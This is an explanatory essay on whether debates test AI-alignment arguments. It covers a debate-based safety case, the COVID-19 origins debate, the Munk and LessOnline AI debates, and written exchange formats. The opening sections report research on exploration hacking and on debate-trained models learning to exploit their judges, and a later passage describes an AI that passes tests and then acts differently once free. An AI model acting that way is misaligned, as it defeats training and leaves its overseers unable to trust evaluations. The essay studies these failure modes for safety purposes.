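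The sketch's four main claims are that training has made the system good at debate, that a system good at debate gives correct answers most of the time, that continued training keeps the error rate low during use, and that the remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster in this setting. The sketch is itself an alignment argument in the form of a chain, and Buhl and colleagues are unusually open about its weaknesses. They list the evidence for each claim beside it, along with "defeaters", facts that would undermine that evidence. They leave a blank box where they have no evidence.

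Buhl and colleagues leave the box for stability blank. They also don't know how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain successful strategies during training so that training will not reinforce them. They expect random mistakes by human judges to cancel out over many debates, but the system would learn to exploit a bias that all judges share. Prover-estimator debate also does not stop a prover from changing the meaning of a word between parts of an argument, which separate questioning was designed to catch. Buhl and colleagues hope that someone will combine the two methods. They conclude that their argument is "not that strong with current techniques".

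Later experiments have not filled these gaps. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first complete trial of prover-estimator debate with trained language models, using long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory but still report misaligned incentives. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) reports that training on debate games made models' proposals more accurate but also taught them to exploit the judge. The same training can produce both results because it rewards a debater for persuading the judge.

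### Which results apply to human teams?

The problem of hidden errors applies to human teams, since it was found in debates between people. The arithmetic of searching a long chain is the same no matter who searches it. Human teams can also use several of the remedies. They can publish the whole argument in advance, with a list of defeaters like the one in the safety case. The attacking team can give a probability for each step instead of having to produce a fatal error, and the judges can record how much of the argument anyone examined. If the attackers say that ten particular steps probably contain a mistake, the judges can ask for their reasons and send those steps to a specialist after the debate.

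The mathematical guarantees do not carry over to debates between human teams. The PSPACE result assumes perfect play, and prover-estimator debate assumes debaters that have trained until neither can do much better. Its scores separate honest from dishonest provers only on average over many debates, whereas two human teams might meet only twice. It also assumes that the estimator can do nearly everything the prover can, but an attacking team without access to an AI company's unpublished experiments is in a much weaker position.

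The theory also sets an honest debater against a dishonest one, but both teams in an alignment debate may believe what they say. Sincere people can produce an obfuscated argument by accident and will then defend it in good faith. This happened in the theory of debate itself, when an early version of the prover-estimator paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three other researchers found the mistake, repaired the proof and joined the paper as co-authors. The corrected version is dated July 2026, 13 months after the paper first appeared.

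## What did a $100,000 debate on the origin of COVID-19 show?

In a debate that ended in early 2024, opponents argued for about 15 hours over whether COVID-19 reached people from infected animals or from a laboratory in Wuhan. The debate is instructive for AI alignment because it tested a long, uncertain argument before judges who published their reasons and numerical estimates.

Rootclaim, a project of the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, applies Bayesian reasoning to disputed questions. Its analyses start with the odds between two explanations and multiply them by a number, called a Bayes factor, for each piece of evidence. Evidence that is five times as likely under one explanation as under the other multiplies the odds in favor of the first by five. Rootclaim had concluded that the virus probably leaked from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions against anyone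 willing to debate them. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student with no debating experience, accepted.

### Stakes, judges and format

Each side put $100,000 into escrow. The blogger Scott Alexander (2024) held the money until there was a result, charging a $1,000 fee, and later described the debate in *Practically-A-Book Review*. Each judge's vote was worth $50,000, so both sides would have broken even on a split decision, apart from expenses.

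The two sides advertised for judges on an online forum and agreed on Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work, mostly checking claims and writing a verdict.

The stake was a large part of Miller's wealth. He expected a fair judge to side with him 80% of the time, which gave him a 4% chance of losing both votes (0.2 × 0.2). That figure is correct only if the judges' errors were independent. If they always voted alike, the risk would be 20%. Miller mainly feared that nerves would ruin his performance, which would have affected both votes.

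The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the genetics of the virus and the weighing of the evidence. In each, both sides had 90 minutes to present a case, followed by up to three hours of questions from the judges and from each other. The sides shared slides ten days before each session, the judges sent written questions, and the debaters replied in writing two days before the session. Yuri Deigin, a biotechnology entrepreneur who had studied the leak hypothesis, replaced Wilf for the genetics session. Miller argued all three sessions himself.

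### What the two sides argued

The first five officially confirmed patients were vendors at Wuhan's Huanan seafood market. About half of the first 40 patients had links to the market. Some stalls sold raccoon dogs, which can carry coronaviruses, and Miller argued that the virus had passed from wild animals to people there. Wilf replied that a laboratory worker could have started the outbreak weeks earlier, and that an infected person then brought the virus to the crowded, badly ventilated market, where it spread easily.

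Wilf cited 92 suspicious illnesses as evidence of earlier spread, along with a man named Chen who reportedly fell ill three days before the first market case. Miller answered that investigators for the World Health Organization had reviewed and rejected all 92 cases. Chen, he said, had gone to the hospital that day about his teeth and caught the virus there eight days later. Miller also pointed out that infections doubled about every 3.5 days. An outbreak that began four weeks earlier would have doubled eight more times and produced 256 times as many cases, which hospitals could hardly have missed.

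Miller's answer about the 92 cases was less conclusive than it sounded. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* (2024), Alexander explains that the investigators traced only 67 of these patients and tested their blood more than a year later, when antibodies might have faded. All the tests were negative, but the investigators said they could not rule out earlier spread.

In the genetics session, Deigin relied on a 2018 research proposal in which the Wuhan Institute of Virology and American partners asked for money to add a furin cleavage site to bat coronaviruses. A furin cleavage site is a short stretch of the spike protein that an enzyme in the human airway can cut, which helps the virus infect cells there. The COVID-19 virus has such a site, but none of its known close relatives do. The site appears as 12 genetic letters in a row that the nearest relative lacks.

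Miller replied that the funder had rejected the proposal, and that the proposal assigned the engineering to the University of North Carolina. He added that the Wuhan institute's published lists contained no virus close enough to serve as a starting point, and that the site was a strange choice because engineers had a standard version that experts expected to work better. Deigin answered that laboratories often have a backlog of unpublished viruses, and that researchers might have chosen an unusual site to test it or to make the virus easier to track.

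In the last session, the debaters returned to the market. Wilf noted that several new outbreaks had begun at seafood markets without any wild animals when China had almost no COVID-19, so the virus must spread easily in such markets. Miller replied that imported frozen fish had carried the virus into those markets, which he thought supported the idea that markets start outbreaks when they sell something infected.

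### The verdicts and the numbers

Both judges decided in favor of Miller. Stansifer's written decision was 30,000 words long and van Treuren's was 10,000. Both decisions included a Bayesian calculation, but neither judge based his verdict on it. Stansifer doubted that the method was appropriate, but he had criticized Rootclaim's calculations at length and attempted his own out of fairness. Van Treuren reached his verdict intuitively, did the calculation separately, and was relieved when the results agreed. He thought that Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because people still use intuition to choose the numbers.

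Alexander put the calculations side by side with his own. The table shows the steps that matter most, and the bottom row also includes several smaller factors. "Leak ×20" means that the evidence is 20 times as likely if the virus leaked from the laboratory as if it came from animals, and "animals ×20" means the reverse.

| Step | Wilf | Miller | Stansifer | Van Treuren | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
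| Starting odds, given an outbreak in Wuhan | leak ×80 | leak ×4.4 | leak ×128 | leak ×165 | leak ×16 |
| First known cases at the market | animals ×2 | animals ×4,000 | animals ×2,000 | animals ×1,000 | animals ×500 |
| A new 12-letter furin site | leak ×20 | leak ×5 | leak ×20 | leak ×25 | leak ×50 |
| The site's unusual form | animals ×4 | animals ×2,000 | no effect | animals ×59 | animals ×4 |
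| No known starting virus | animals ×2 | animals ×1,000 | animals ×2 | animals ×100 | animals ×2 |
| Tools needed to engineer that virus | no effect | animals ×100 | animals ×5 | animals ×10 | no effect |
| **Total odds** | **leak, 533 to 1** | **animals, 5 × 10²⁰ to 1** | **animals, 1,302 to 1** | **animals, 285 to 1** | **animals, 17 to 1** |

Wilf's and Miller's totals differ by 23 powers of ten. Miller did not mean his numbers seriously, but even without them the totals differ by a factor of nearly 700,000. Daniel Filan, who followed the debate and made his own calculation, got 25 to 1 for animals. The four people who were not debating, including Filan, gave odds ranging from 17 to 1 to 1,302 to 1, a 77-fold difference. All four favored animals, so the difference did not affect the result. On a more evenly balanced question, a difference that large could leave one judge 90% confident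 in a leak and another 90% confident in animals.

The market evidence was close to a crux. If Wilf's factor of 2 replaces the other market figures and nothing else changes, Alexander's total becomes 15 to 1 for a leak, van Treuren's becomes almost 2 to 1 for a leak, and Stansifer's falls to 1.3 to 1 for animals. Conversely, Wilf's total becomes about 2 to 1 for animals if he uses Stansifer's market figure. In his reply to Alexander, *COVID origins debate* (2024), Wilf also treated the market as the decisive point.

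How can one fact be worth a factor of 2 or a factor of 4,000? Miller argued that about one in 10,000 residents of Wuhan worked at the market, so a leak would produce a first known case there only one time in 10,000. But a Bayes factor also depends on the chance of the same evidence under the other explanation. Alexander assumed that a natural outbreak in Wuhan would begin at that market 25% of the time:

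0.25 / 0.0001 = 2,500

He then divided this by five, mainly because Wilf disagreed so strongly, and got 500. Wilf put the chance that a natural outbreak would first show up at the market at less than 3%, since the first SARS virus had mostly reached people through restaurants and other food handlers. He put the chance for a leak at 1% or more, because the market was so large and busy. These figures give a factor of less than 3. Alexander replied that scientists had warned about markets of this kind years before the pandemic, and that a leak should have caused a cluster of cases somewhere else first.

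### Why does Rootclaim think it lost?

Wilf accepted the result of the debate but disagreed with the conclusion, and by the end Rootclaim had raised its probability of a leak. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, blames how the two sides presented their numbers. Rootclaim had kept its factors moderate to allow for mistakes in its reasoning. For example, Wilf said he could have put the odds against a natural furin site at a million to one, but he used 20 to one. Miller made no such allowance. Wilf argues that when the judges could not tell who was right, they took something like an average, which favored Miller because his numbers were more extreme.

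The table can be used to partly check Wilf's complaint. The midpoint between two factors is the square root of their product, so the midpoint for the market is about 89. The judges used 1,000 and 2,000, so they largely accepted Miller's figure instead of splitting the difference. But for the last three steps, the midpoints are about 89, 45 and 10, and van Treuren used 59, 100 and 10. If he had used Wilf's figures for those steps, his calculation would have favored a leak by about 26 to 1. The same change would barely have affected Stansifer's total. Wilf's complaint could therefore be right about van Treuren's calculation, though van Treuren had also reached his verdict without that calculation.

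Wilf also objected more generally that odds of 10,000 to one are rarely believable outside well-understood fields. A DNA match might have a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring by coincidence, but a laboratory mix-up is far more likely, so the match is weaker evidence of guilt than the one-in-a-billion figure implies. Alexander agreed, but warned that it isn't obvious how far to take this correction. Someone who listed 100 absurd reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow and gave each a 1% chance would be left with only a 37% chance of sunrise.

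Wilf also believed that Miller had won on details while the judges lost sight of the larger picture. Alexander had some sympathy for this, since a believer in UFOs could win every exchange about one witness's honesty without making alien visits more likely. But he thought that Wilf had never managed to explain what the larger picture was, and that Miller's evidence withstood questioning while Rootclaim's did not.

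Finally, Rootclaim blames the format. Wilf wanted a written debate, which would depend less on memory and quick thinking, and he wanted the judges to say more often what they were thinking. Rootclaim now offers a 30-day exchange in a shared document before any live debate. The word limit falls by 30% with each turn so that neither side can flood the document, and the judges comment between turns. The live debate may use only material from the document unless the judges ask for more or both sides agree to allow it.

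Alexander found Wilf's changes reasonable but doubted they would have altered this result. A rematch might have shown who was right. Wilf was willing, but Miller declined.

### The correction about Miller's odds

During the debate, Miller showed a slide that multiplied the probabilities of about 20 unlikely steps to get odds of about 10²⁵ to one against a lab leak. In his first account, Alexander called it an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. For example, the slide treated two odd features of the furin site as separate coincidences, although a scientist who made one unusual choice would be more likely to make another. Alexander added that Miller might have been partly joking, but some readers took the number as proof of bad faith.

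Alexander later apologized. During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to one for a leak, to show where the evidence would lead without any allowance for human error. Miller's slide parodied that figure. When Alexander prepared his comparison, Wilf asked him to use the adjusted figures on Rootclaim's website. Miller had never worked out adjusted figures and didn't ask for a change. The published comparison therefore used Rootclaim's cautious estimates but took Miller's numbers from the parody.

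This also weakens any comparison of the two debaters' columns in the table. Organizers who ask for probabilities should tell both debaters whether to allow for errors in their own reasoning, and let them confirm the figures before publication.

### The case and its advocate

The debate made each side answer objections that it could have ignored online. Wilf had to explain how the virus could have spread for weeks without leaving another cluster, and Miller had to admit that an outbreak so near a major coronavirus laboratory was a real coincidence. Miller also misstated which laboratory mice would produce a certain mutation in the virus, and corrected himself during the debate. Alexander, whose estimate of the probability that the virus came from animals rose from about 50% to 90%, thought he had learned more from 15 hours of debate than he would have from 15 hours of reading.

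He still could not tell exactly why Wilf was so sure of a lab leak. The published numbers show that the two disagreed about the market, but neither persuaded the other about how to estimate the chance of an outbreak appearing there.

The debate also could not show how much of the result was due to Miller himself. He seemed to remember every detail of every study and had slides ready for almost any challenge. In his closing argument, Wilf said that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone else in the world. The debaters never swapped sides, and no second pair argued the same case. Both judges watched the same performance, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two votes from separate debates would be.

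Two prediction markets, where people bet on future events, suggest that some observers made this distinction. In one, traders at first gave Rootclaim a 70% chance of winning the debate, but Miller became the strong favorite as recordings of the sessions came out. In the other, on whether COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory, the probability fell only from about 70% to 60%. Alexander noted that these traders may have thought Miller was a better debater than his case deserved, or that most of them may not have watched the debate.

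Like the judges, respondents in a survey of 168 scientists from 47 countries favored an animal origin. A group of experienced forecasters put its probability at 75%, although they had used the debate as one of their sources. But the dispute continues. The economist Andrew Levin multiplied four Bayes factors and got 14,900 to 1 in favor of a leak, which is more extreme than either judge's total and in the opposite direction. The physicist Michael Weissman (2026) argues that cases had spread fairly widely before anyone fell ill at the market. If he is right, the evidence that most influenced the judges is much weaker than they thought.

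### What did the debate cost?

The judges earned $10,000 in total, or about $50 an hour, which is low for people with their training. At that rate, two judges for each of the 40 debates in a control with planted errors would cost $400,000 for 8,000 hours of work.

Agreeing on terms can also be difficult. Wilf and the anti-vaccine campaigner Steve Kirsch had spent a year trying to choose judges for another debate. Alexander had once discussed a bet with Wilf about vitamin D, but they could not agree on terms. Alexander believes good judges are available only when many intelligent people are still undecided on the question, and that a large stake helps because neither side then objects to paying the judges.

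Rootclaim argues that a public bet shows who is confident, but willingness to bet also depends on who can afford to lose. Wilf had sold a company to PayPal for $169 million, so $100,000 meant far less to him than to Miller, and many well-informed people could not have taken the bet. Rootclaim now lets challengers pool their money and will accept stakes as low as $10,000 from people already active in the debate. A stake also gives debaters a reason to defend a weak point instead of conceding it.

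### Evidence about the past and about future AI

The judges had to decide which of two explanations for a past event was more likely, whereas a motion about Carlsmith's report has to include a level of future risk.

Both sides in the COVID-19 debate could examine patient records, viral genomes, swabs from the market and the text of a grant proposal. The record had serious gaps, partly because Chinese officials had the market's animals killed before anyone tested the raccoon dogs. Still, many of the smaller disputes were about facts, such as the day Chen fell ill. The debaters could also count earlier outbreaks, but Wilf still assumed one natural coronavirus pandemic every 20 years and Stansifer one every 160. There are no earlier cases to count for the premise that power-seeking AI would permanently disempower humanity.

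Researchers can run new experiments on existing AI systems, while nobody can repeat the events of December 2019 in Wuhan. If two teams disagree about whether a training method removes deceptive behavior from a particular model, they can test the method on that model. They would still have to judge what the result implies about much more capable systems and what companies would do with it.

The four neutral estimates of COVID-19's origin differed most on a similar kind of question. Their factors differed by up to 50-fold for whether the laboratory had a suitable virus and up to 59-fold for whether its scientists would have built such an odd furin site, but by at most about sixfold for the market.

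## What have live public debates about AI risk tested?

Public debates about AI risk are usually much shorter than the one about COVID-19, and they leave any verdict to an audience instead of paid judges. The clearest example with a team on each side was the Munk Debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023. The Munk Debates sell tickets to the public and poll the audience before and after each event.

### The 2023 Munk Debate

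The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal, and Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Each debater spoke for six minutes and gave a short rebuttal. The four then debated freely for about 40 minutes before their closing statements.

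At the start of the Munk debate on AI, 67% of the audience supported the motion, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing to the attackers, which implies a final vote of about 64% to 36%. Under the Oxford rule, the side that gains more support wins, so the attackers won even though nearly two-thirds of the voters still supported the motion.

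The motion specified no deadline or level of probability, and the word "poses" was ambiguous. LeCun argued that there was no existential threat because engineers would make AI safe. Bengio and Tegmark argued that people had to admit the threat in order to deal with it. Someone who thought the danger was real but expected people to prevent it could reasonably have voted either way.

### Which steps did the attackers dispute?

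Most of the attackers' objections correspond to steps in Carlsmith's argument. Bengio also stressed that malicious people could misuse AI, which is a separate route to disaster.

| Step | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that outperforms the best humans | Accepted it, but thought today's language models would not lead there | Rejected it for the foreseeable future, since researchers in the 1960s had also been too optimistic |
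| Companies will deploy dangerous systems | Nobody would be stupid enough to build an AI they could not control | AI will remain less capable than people for a long time |
| Such systems are hard to make safe | Engineers will make AI docile, and intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate | A truly intelligent system would understand what people want |
| Malicious people could cause a catastrophe with AI | Well-meaning people will have better AI | AI will not make existing threats much worse |

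LeCun and Mitchell contradicted each other on the first step. This matters less than it seems, because the argument fails if any of its premises is false. A listener who gave Mitchell a 30% chance of being right about the first step, and LeCun a 30% chance of being right about safety if Mitchell was wrong, would give the argument only a 49% chance of surviving both objections (0.7 × 0.7). But the vote could not show which objection had persuaded anyone. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had interviewed all four debaters for The Hub (2023) before the event. Interviews like these would be a good place to ask both members of a team the same question and publish their answers side by side.

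LeCun believed he knew in outline how to build a human-level AI that would obey people. This was the claim that most needed examination, because much of his case depended on it. If the design worked, the third premise would be much weaker. If it didn't, his reply about malicious people would be weaker too, because nobody would have a safe AI to use against them. The debate barely addressed the technical question of whether the design would work.

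The debaters spent time on matters the motion did not cover. They argued about what governments should do, and Mitchell said that talk of extinction distracted people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Even if she was right, AI could still be an existential threat.

Listeners could also lose track of which step of the argument a number belonged to. One careful summary of the debate gave Bengio's figure of 10% to 50% as the probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio then explained that it was the probability of superhuman AI, and that he had got it from a show of hands at a workshop.

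### Did the losing team argue worse?

Supporters of the motion who had expected an easy win thought their side had explained itself badly. Bengio and Tegmark's reasoning was hard for newcomers to follow, whereas the reply that people have always feared new technology is easy to understand. A skeptic about AI risk considered Bengio the best of the four debaters but thought Tegmark relied too much on speculation and on the authority of other researchers. The skeptic was also annoyed that Tegmark kept asking his opponents for probabilities. Judges scoring each premise would have needed those probabilities, so asking for them can help test an argument even when it makes a debater less popular with the audience.

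Other people doubted that the vote was good evidence about the arguments. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organizers collected the final votes by email. The number of replies is unknown, and the people who replied may have differed from those who voted at the start. The reported size of the swing also varied. The official figure was three points, but an early account put it at six and Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* put it at four.

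Missing votes are a problem at other debates too. When Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, the margin between them moved by six votes, but 20 fewer people took a side in the second vote than in the first.

### Why is a vote swing a poor measure?

Suppose 100 people attend a debate and all vote sincerely before and after it. As in Toronto, 67 start in favor of the motion and 33 against. The defenders persuade four of their 33 opponents, or 12%, and the attackers persuade seven of the 67 supporters, or 10%. The final vote is 64 to 36. Support for the motion has fallen by three points, so the attackers win, even though the defenders persuaded a larger share of their opponents.

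If each team had persuaded about 9% of the audience members who initially disagreed with it, the swing would also have been three points. The side that starts ahead has fewer people to win over and more supporters to lose, so the Munk result is about what one would expect from two equally persuasive teams.

In the example, 11 people changed their minds, but the swing was three points. Munk Debates (2023) overlooked this difference when it reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions.

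O'Connell found six real cases of this kind among 88 debates in the Intelligence Squared series. In each, the official winner had persuaded a smaller share of both the undecided voters and the other side's supporters than the loser had. One was a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous. The side for the motion started with 57% of the vote and won over 44% of its opponents' supporters, while the side against it won over only 26%. The side for the motion also did better among undecided voters. It still lost, because its support fell by one percentage point while the other side's rose by ten.

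In seven of the debates, at least 60% of the audience supported the motion at the start, and the attackers won six of them. O'Connell found that when the winner is decided by comparing the shares that each side persuaded, a side that starts with at least half the vote nearly always wins, so that rule does not remove the problem.

An outside analysis of 119 debates, which Open to Debate published on its website, likewise found that popular positions tend to lose support, most strongly in debates on science and technology. The median shift toward the winner in those debates was 15.3 points, so a three-point shift is small for a debate about AI.

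Voters can also misstate their view in the first vote. Someone who opposes the motion can vote for it before the debate and against it afterwards, which counts as a conversion. If three people in an audience of 100 did this, they would produce a three-point swing without anyone changing their mind. There is no evidence that this happened in Toronto, but it has been proposed at another debate. In *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, Epstein, who directs the Soho Forum debate series, writes that the attacking side publicly proposed such voting before a debate there. That side then won by 2.43 points.

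Epstein doubted that the proposal had affected the result but called it "open to question". The forum counts only people who vote both times, which solves the problem of missing votes but doesn't stop people from voting falsely. Epstein also counts any margin under five points as a tie. By that standard, the Munk Debate was a tie, as were 14 of the forum's first 60 debates.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected to before-and-after voting even though he had just won a debate under it. He points out in Econlib's *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results* that a debater who defends a position that nobody in the audience holds at the start cannot lose. A fringe objection to an alignment argument could therefore win a public debate just because it was new to the audience.

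### Does the result depend on who comes?

The Munk Debates have not returned to AI since 2023. The Cambridge Union held a debate in February 2026, but some of the most detailed audience figures from that year come from a Harvard event that had no opposing team. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who came to hear Soares, MIRI's president, argue that superintelligence would cause human extinction. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better than other kinds of AI would because they learn from human writing.

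Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares matched the before and after answers of 89 people. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range.

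This is a better measure than the Munk vote because it tracks the same people, records probabilities and counts movement in both directions. It also shows that the result depends on the audience. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, the average estimate rose by 12 points and nobody's fell. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two people's estimates fell and nobody's rose, for an average drop of four points. The same debate would have looked like a clear success for Soares with an audience of newcomers, and might have looked like a small defeat with an audience of experts.

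Ten experts are too few to show that the event made experts less worried. Newcomers may have changed their answers because they had more to learn or because they were less able to spot weaknesses in the argument, and the survey results don't show which. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the main speaker, although their answers were anonymous. The survey asked for one overall probability, so it gives no more information than the Munk vote about which premises people found convincing.

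### Three claims at LessOnline

At LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, Liron Shapira hosted a debate on June 6, 2026, that did separate the premises. Shapira runs *Doom Debates*, a show that aims to raise awareness of extinction from AI. Shapira (2026) defended three claims alone against a line of challengers from the audience:

1. Godlike superintelligence is coming soon.
2. People will not align the first superintelligences.
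3. Even if they do, the resulting balance of power will be lethal.

Each claim had a limit of 15 minutes. Everyone in the audience had a flag, and when about half raised theirs, the next challenger took over. Nobody voted on the claims or declared a winner.

The first claim was too vague to test. One challenger argued that training a godlike AI might need more electricity than the world can supply, and doubted that such an AI would arrive before 2032. Shapira replied that the human brain runs on 20 watts and that 2032 still counted as soon. He told another challenger that soon could mean the next ten years, but that 2050 would also be "pretty soon". That challenger doubted that excellent AI programmers would lead straight to godlike AI, and the two ended up agreeing that they were uncertain. With a deadline in the claim, they could have found out whether they disagreed.

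On the second claim, Shapira compared AI testing to an exam that a student aces by cheating. Developers mostly check how a system behaves, so it could look aligned and then act differently once free. Ishan, a challenger, answered that training starts with a blank system that has no wish to kill anyone, and asked for evidence that it would develop such a wish and hide it. Shapira replied that superintelligent programs that copy themselves would spread much as life spread over the Earth, and Ishan said that this claim needed evidence too.

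Another challenger, Slava, argued that future AI would consist of many agents working together like a company, so people and simpler AIs could monitor their messages. Shapira agreed that monitoring would help with an organization designed that way, but said it would not help with a runaway program that had reason to hide its workings. Peter, the last to challenge the second claim, thought a more intelligent AI would place more value on life. Shapira replied that an intelligent system can pursue any goal, and that AIs that set land aside for humans would lose out to AIs that used every resource to copy themselves.

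### What did splitting the case reveal?

Debating the third claim led to the clearest discovery. Shapira expected a dangerous arms race if many parties each had a superintelligence that obeyed them, but he had already conceded that a single dominant, aligned AI would avoid one. William, a challenger, then pointed out that the leading laboratories were perhaps a month or more ahead of the rest. An aligned superintelligence with that lead could stop rivals from building their own, and Shapira expected AI to improve very quickly once it reached a certain level.

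A few minutes later, another challenger, Marius, identified the unstated premise. The written claim included only the assumption that people could align superintelligence, but Shapira also assumed several competing centers of power when he defended it. Asked how many, he said at least five and perhaps 5,000. Asked whether a single winner was more likely, he said, "I haven't thought about it. I could go either way."

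How much this damages the whole case depends on how the claims fit together. Marius called them a three-step chain, but the third is a fallback for people who reject the second. If misaligned superintelligence always causes extinction, the overall probability is:

P(first) × [P(second) + (1 − P(second)) × P(third)]

Suppose a listener gives the three claims 80%, 70% and 60%, and Marius's objection lowers the third to 30%. The overall probability falls only from about 70% to 63%, so the hidden premise is a minor gap for this listener. For someone more hopeful about alignment, who gives the second claim 20%, the overall probability falls from 54% to 35%, which makes the same premise close to a crux.

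The formula also shows that Shapira's list leaves out a separate claim in MIRI's argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Peter came closest to disputing this claim when he suggested that an AI might protect humans as people protect the spotted owl's forests.

The meaning of "align" also changed between claims. In the discussion of the second claim, Ishan took a misaligned AI to be one that does not care about humanity's interests, and Shapira did not object. In the discussion of the third, Shapira agreed that an aligned AI is one that does what its user wants. An AI could do what its user wants without caring about humanity's interests. William's argument depends on this difference, because an obedient AI would stop its rivals for humanity's benefit only if its owners wanted that.

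### What did rotation cost?

Each of the ten turns lasted about two to five minutes. When the flags went up on Ishan's first turn, Shapira was still answering his request for evidence. The next challenger raised a different objection, and nobody returned to Ishan's request. It was probably the most useful question asked about the second claim, since researchers can study whether training gives existing models goals that they hide.

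Rotating the challengers did less harm on the third claim because the later challengers continued William's argument. Marius began by saying that Shapira had not answered it properly. Three people spent about ten minutes on this line of questioning, and time ran out just as Shapira said the size of the leading laboratory's advantage would be an interesting subject for a separate debate. Organizers could require each new challenger to finish the open question before raising another.

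The flags are hard to interpret. Shapira told the audience that some of them probably expressed dislike of his own answers, and others may have meant that a point was settled or that people were bored. The vote kept the event lively, but it has little value as a measure of the arguments, and nobody recorded what the audience believed about each claim before or after.

### Conjecture's offer and the case against it

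Some people who worry about AI risk want many more such events. Conjecture, an AI company where most staff expect advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, has a standing offer to debate the subject in public. Anyone can propose a topic and a platform by email, though Conjecture prefers a live discussion on YouTube or Twitch. It gives priority to people with more reach or prominence and promises to explain any refusal.

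Conjecture argues that public debates spread truth by testing ideas and filtering out weak arguments. It also argues that debating in public forces people either to stay consistent over time or to change their beliefs when new evidence appears. The second argument is stronger, because a recording lets anyone compare what a debater said in 2023 with what they say later, regardless of who won. For example, Shapira's concession about a single dominant AI is now on record.

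The main objection came from a reader who was disappointed by the offer. The reader argued that public debates rarely converge on the truth, because many claims sound good on stage but fail under careful analysis, and debaters feel pressure to say whatever looks good to the audience. In an Econlib post, Caplan suspects that the arguments that win the most votes are ones the audience has rarely heard, can grasp at once and immediately finds appealing. An argument that needs a long explanation gains little, and most disputed steps in alignment arguments need one.

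Favoring prominent debaters adds to the problem. They help reach a large audience, but the best objection to a premise may come from a specialist with no following. Organizers who want to test an argument would do better to choose opponents by the quality of their written objections.

Even people who challenge others to debates may share these doubts. In the fall of 2026, Scott Alexander, who had found the COVID-19 debate informative, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Podcasters and debating societies quickly offered to host it. Pinker replied in an open letter that in-person debates seemed confrontational and not truth-seeking. Alexander (2026) agreed in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker had listed his arguments and invited a reply in the same spirit, so Alexander answered him in writing.

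## Do written or cooperative exchanges test an argument better?

Alexander had learned a lot from the COVID-19 debate, but he shared Pinker's doubts about in-person debates and wrote that he had never meant the challenge as a way to find the truth. He thought Pinker's public writing about AI was dishonorable, and he wanted to read it back to him on a stage and watch him try to defend it.

The case against team debate also starts from the debaters' desire to win. They look for errors in the other side's case but have little reason to reveal errors in their own. Suppose a defending team notices, a week before the event, that the main experiment behind its third premise does not measure what everyone thought it did. A test should bring that kind of error to light, but the team has a strong reason to keep quiet about it. If nobody could win or lose, the team would have little reason to hide it.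 Debating can also shift debaters' own beliefs toward their assigned side, as Schwardmann and colleagues found at university tournaments.

Some people therefore want to drop the contest. *Better debates* (tsvibt, 2023) proposes conversations with no sides, vote or fixed motion, in which participants treat a disagreement as a clue that someone's picture of the world is wrong or incomplete. They would meet several times and collect data between meetings. Helpers would check simple claims on the spot and keep a visible map of the argument. A facilitator would point out evaded questions and ask each person to pass an "ideological Turing test" by stating the other's view as well as someone who holds it.

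tsvibt calls this list armchair speculation and suggests trying it first on questions that data can settle, such as whether to take a certain food supplement, and only later on AI policy. One reader, who had held a leading role in a small political party, warned that unstructured conversations tend to go to whoever speaks better or is more willing to talk over the other person. The reader preferred a limit on the number of claims and as many rounds as the participants need. Dropping the motion also has a cost. Without an exact sentence in dispute, it is hard to say afterwards what the conversation tested.

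### Statements revised until neither side wants to change them

In a comment on tsvibt's post, the forum user cousin_it proposed a written format with two sides and no judge. Each participant writes a statement of up to 10,000 words, and they exchange statements simultaneously, through an intermediary if necessary. Each then takes a day to fix the weak points the other's statement exposed and to attack the other's weak points in advance. They repeat the exchange until both are satisfied, and then publish the final versions side by side.

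The participants are writing for the public, not to change each other's minds. Each knows that the other will see every false claim before the public does and can rebut it in the next draft. cousin_it expected only the best arguments to survive, and compared the end point to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own move.

This format removes several of the problems with live debate. Part of Wilf's complaint about the COVID-19 debate was that it required a good memory and quick replies, which this format does not. Neither side can save a point until the other has no time to answer. But there may be no equilibrium. With a word limit, a writer who strengthens one section has to shorten another, and the opponent can then attack the shortened section. This could go on forever, though in practice the two will stop when they are tired or think further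 changes are not worth the effort.

Publishing only the final statements also hides the most useful evidence. If one side drops an argument in the third draft because the other has refuted it, readers never learn that the argument existed or why it failed. People who want to test an argument, rather than present its best surviving version, should publish the drafts too.

### Who should control an obedient superintelligence?

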